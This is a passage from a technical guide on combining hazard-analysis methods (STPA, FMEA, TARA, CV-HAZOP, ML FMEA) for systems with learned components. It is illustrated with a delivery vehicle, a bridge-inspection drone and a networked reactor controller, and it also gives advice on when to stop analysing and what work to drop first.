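Companies already combine methods for this reason. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), Waymo used fault trees and STPA to work backwards from unwanted events, FMEA to work forwards from failures, and its own method for the software that decides how the car behaves.

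### A combination for the delivery vehicle

VDA recommends choosing methods by development phase and feeding later findings back into earlier analyses. For the delivery vehicle, the sequence could be:

| Step | Method | What the next steps receive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scoping | ODD, losses and the limit of five late reactions per million encounters |
| 2 | STPA, including deliberate causes | The 1 s limit on late braking, and a list of learned components and everyone who can change them |
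| 3 | FMEA for hardware, TARA for access routes | Failure rates, attack paths, and safeguards that share a lens, server or key |
| 4 | CV-HAZOP with ISO 21448 | Triggering conditions and the errors they cause |
| 5 | ML FMEA | A trained detector, test data for each condition and a list of remaining gaps |
| 6 | Tests by encounter, combined in a Bayesian network | The rate of late reactions, and the assumptions behind it |
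| 7 | List of data assumptions, with monitors where needed | Checks during operation, and events that reopen earlier steps |
| 8 | Assurance case | Objections that send the team back to a particular step |

The order of the analyses matters. If the team began with ML FMEA, it could not rate the severity of missing images, because it would not yet know how late a detection may come. If it tested before looking for triggering conditions, the test set might not include low sun. TARA comes early because a decision about who holds the update key is hard to reverse once the vehicles are on the road.

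Suppose the tests in step 6 show that the detector often reports people with umbrellas too late, and umbrellas are missing from the list made in step 4. The team adds them to the list and requests images of them in step 5. It does not need to revise the STPA, because the 1 s limit has not changed. If the team instead decides to drive more slowly in rain, it has to return to step 2, because a slower vehicle has a different limit and affects the traffic behind it differently.

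Step 7 continues as long as the vehicles drive. Khan and colleagues likewise conclude that uncertainty arises during operation as well as development and requires continuous assurance.

The team should add FRAM if one operator supervises many vehicles, and add a braking proof once the brake controller's design is stable. The proof is particularly useful if the company expects to replace the detector often, because a new detector doesn't invalidate it.

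### An inspection drone with little data

A company might use a drone to photograph bridges for cracks, with a learned detector to spot thin cables in its path. The drone falls if it hits a cable. The company has recorded 60 approaches to cables without a miss, which shows with 95% confidence only that the miss rate is below about 5%. If it divides these approaches evenly among 12 conditions, each condition has five, which is only enough to show that its miss rate is below about 45%.

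Separate estimates for each condition would therefore be almost useless. Before its next flights, the company should use CV-HAZOP to decide which cables, backgrounds and lighting conditions to record. It should also use a simulation search to find which missed detections the drone can tolerate. FMEA becomes more important because a drone with a broken rotor cannot pull over as a road vehicle can. The STPA also has to treat "land now" as a potentially unsafe command, since there may be people or water below.

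The largest reduction in risk may come from a fence. Suppose records of 3,000 inspections by human pilots show that nobody ever entered the closed area under the bridge. This supports a rate below one in 1,000 inspections. If the drone approaches one cable per flight, and intrusions have nothing to do with missed cables, the chance that it falls while someone is inside the fence is roughly:

0.05 × 0.001 = 5 × 10⁻⁵ per flight

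To support the same figure with the detector alone, the company would need about 60,000 approaches without a miss. The fence also keeps working when the detector encounters an unfamiliar cable. The pilots' records remain relevant only if the new inspections use the same kind of fence in similar places.

### A plant controller on a network

A chemical plant uses a learned controller to regulate a reactor's cooling, and a supplier can log in remotely to maintain it. The system has no camera, so the team can drop CV-HAZOP. An ordinary HAZOP becomes useful again because pipes and valves have specified flows. The team can then analyze deviations such as "no cooling" in an STPA that includes security questions, and examine the remote login in a TARA. These steps should come before any detailed work on the training data, because an intruder might bypass the model and operate the valve directly.

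Suppose the reactor normally runs at 80 °C and becomes dangerous above 110 °C. A safety trip shuts it down when the trip's temperature signal reaches 95 °C. If the controller and the trip share a sensor signal, and an intruder makes that signal read 20 °C too low, the trip acts only when the true temperature reaches 115 °C. A trip that is wired directly to its own sensor, and that nobody can change over the network, still acts at 95 °C. The team should settle the trip's design before it spends months improving the controller.

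Fault injection replaces much of the image testing. In a simulated plant, the team can freeze, delay or shift each sensor signal and record how hot the reactor gets, to find which signals need independent checks. The list of data assumptions should include new raw materials, deposits in the cooling pipes and slow sensor drift, because any of these can move the model's inputs outside the range of its training data.

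Morozov and colleagues want a new risk analysis before each software update in plants where updates can change what the machines do. Repeating every analysis in full would be impractical, so the safety team could rerun the fault-injection tests automatically and revisit the STPA only when an update adds a command, a connection or a new use of the model's output.

### When to stop

According to Sulaman and colleagues, Fleming and co-workers recommend ending the search for causes once the team has an effective countermeasure. For example, if the delivery vehicle is limited to 1 m/s after a restart, the team needs evidence that the limit works, but it does not need to list every reason why an operator might misread the video.

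Two people searching separately can also estimate how much they have missed. In the collision avoidance study, the FMEA analyst found 11 of the 22 STPA hazards, or half. Counted in the same way, that analyst found 19 hazards in total. If these are also half of all the hazards that exist, the total is:

22 × 19 / 11 = 38

Together, the analysts found 30 hazards, so about eight would still be missing. If the two nearly identical camera entries count as one shared hazard, the estimate falls to about six.

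The delivery team could use this when listing triggering conditions. If one engineer finds 24, another finds 20, and 16 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 30. They have found 28 and can start testing. If only 8 appeared on both lists, the estimate would be 60, and they should keep looking. The calculation assumes that all conditions are equally easy to find, but obvious ones tend to appear on both lists, so the estimate is usually too low. It also doesn't account for conditions that neither engineer could imagine.

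The team should also end a discussion when the remaining disagreement is about how often something happens, because an afternoon of recorded approaches will do more to resolve it than another meeting.

### What to drop first

*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) cites findings that STPA is too slow for rapid development and that developers often lack the expertise. But a team can start with its most serious losses. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes a Google pilot in which two engineers worked part-time for five months and found several defects. Fixing them early would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This estimate was made in hindsight, and the incidents concerned the reliability of an online service, so the benefit for a vehicle may differ.

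If time is short, the delivery team should drop work in this order:

1. Entries about model layers that do not predict which images will fail.
2. RPN calculations, since sorting by severity is faster and less misleading.
3. Robustness proofs for the camera network and general novelty monitors.
4. FRAM, if each operator supervises only a few vehicles.
5. The Bayesian network, if the team can test the worst conditions directly with all sensors connected.

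The company should keep the scope, an STPA of the ways to injure someone, the search for triggering conditions, tests by encounter in the worst known conditions, and a check of who can change the software. If this is still too much, it should shrink the ODD before it cuts the analysis further. For example, it could stop deliveries for the two hours after sunrise and the two hours before sunset. The team would then need to show that the vehicles keep to the timetable, but could postpone most of its low-sun testing. On a December day with eight hours of daylight, the company would lose half its delivery time.
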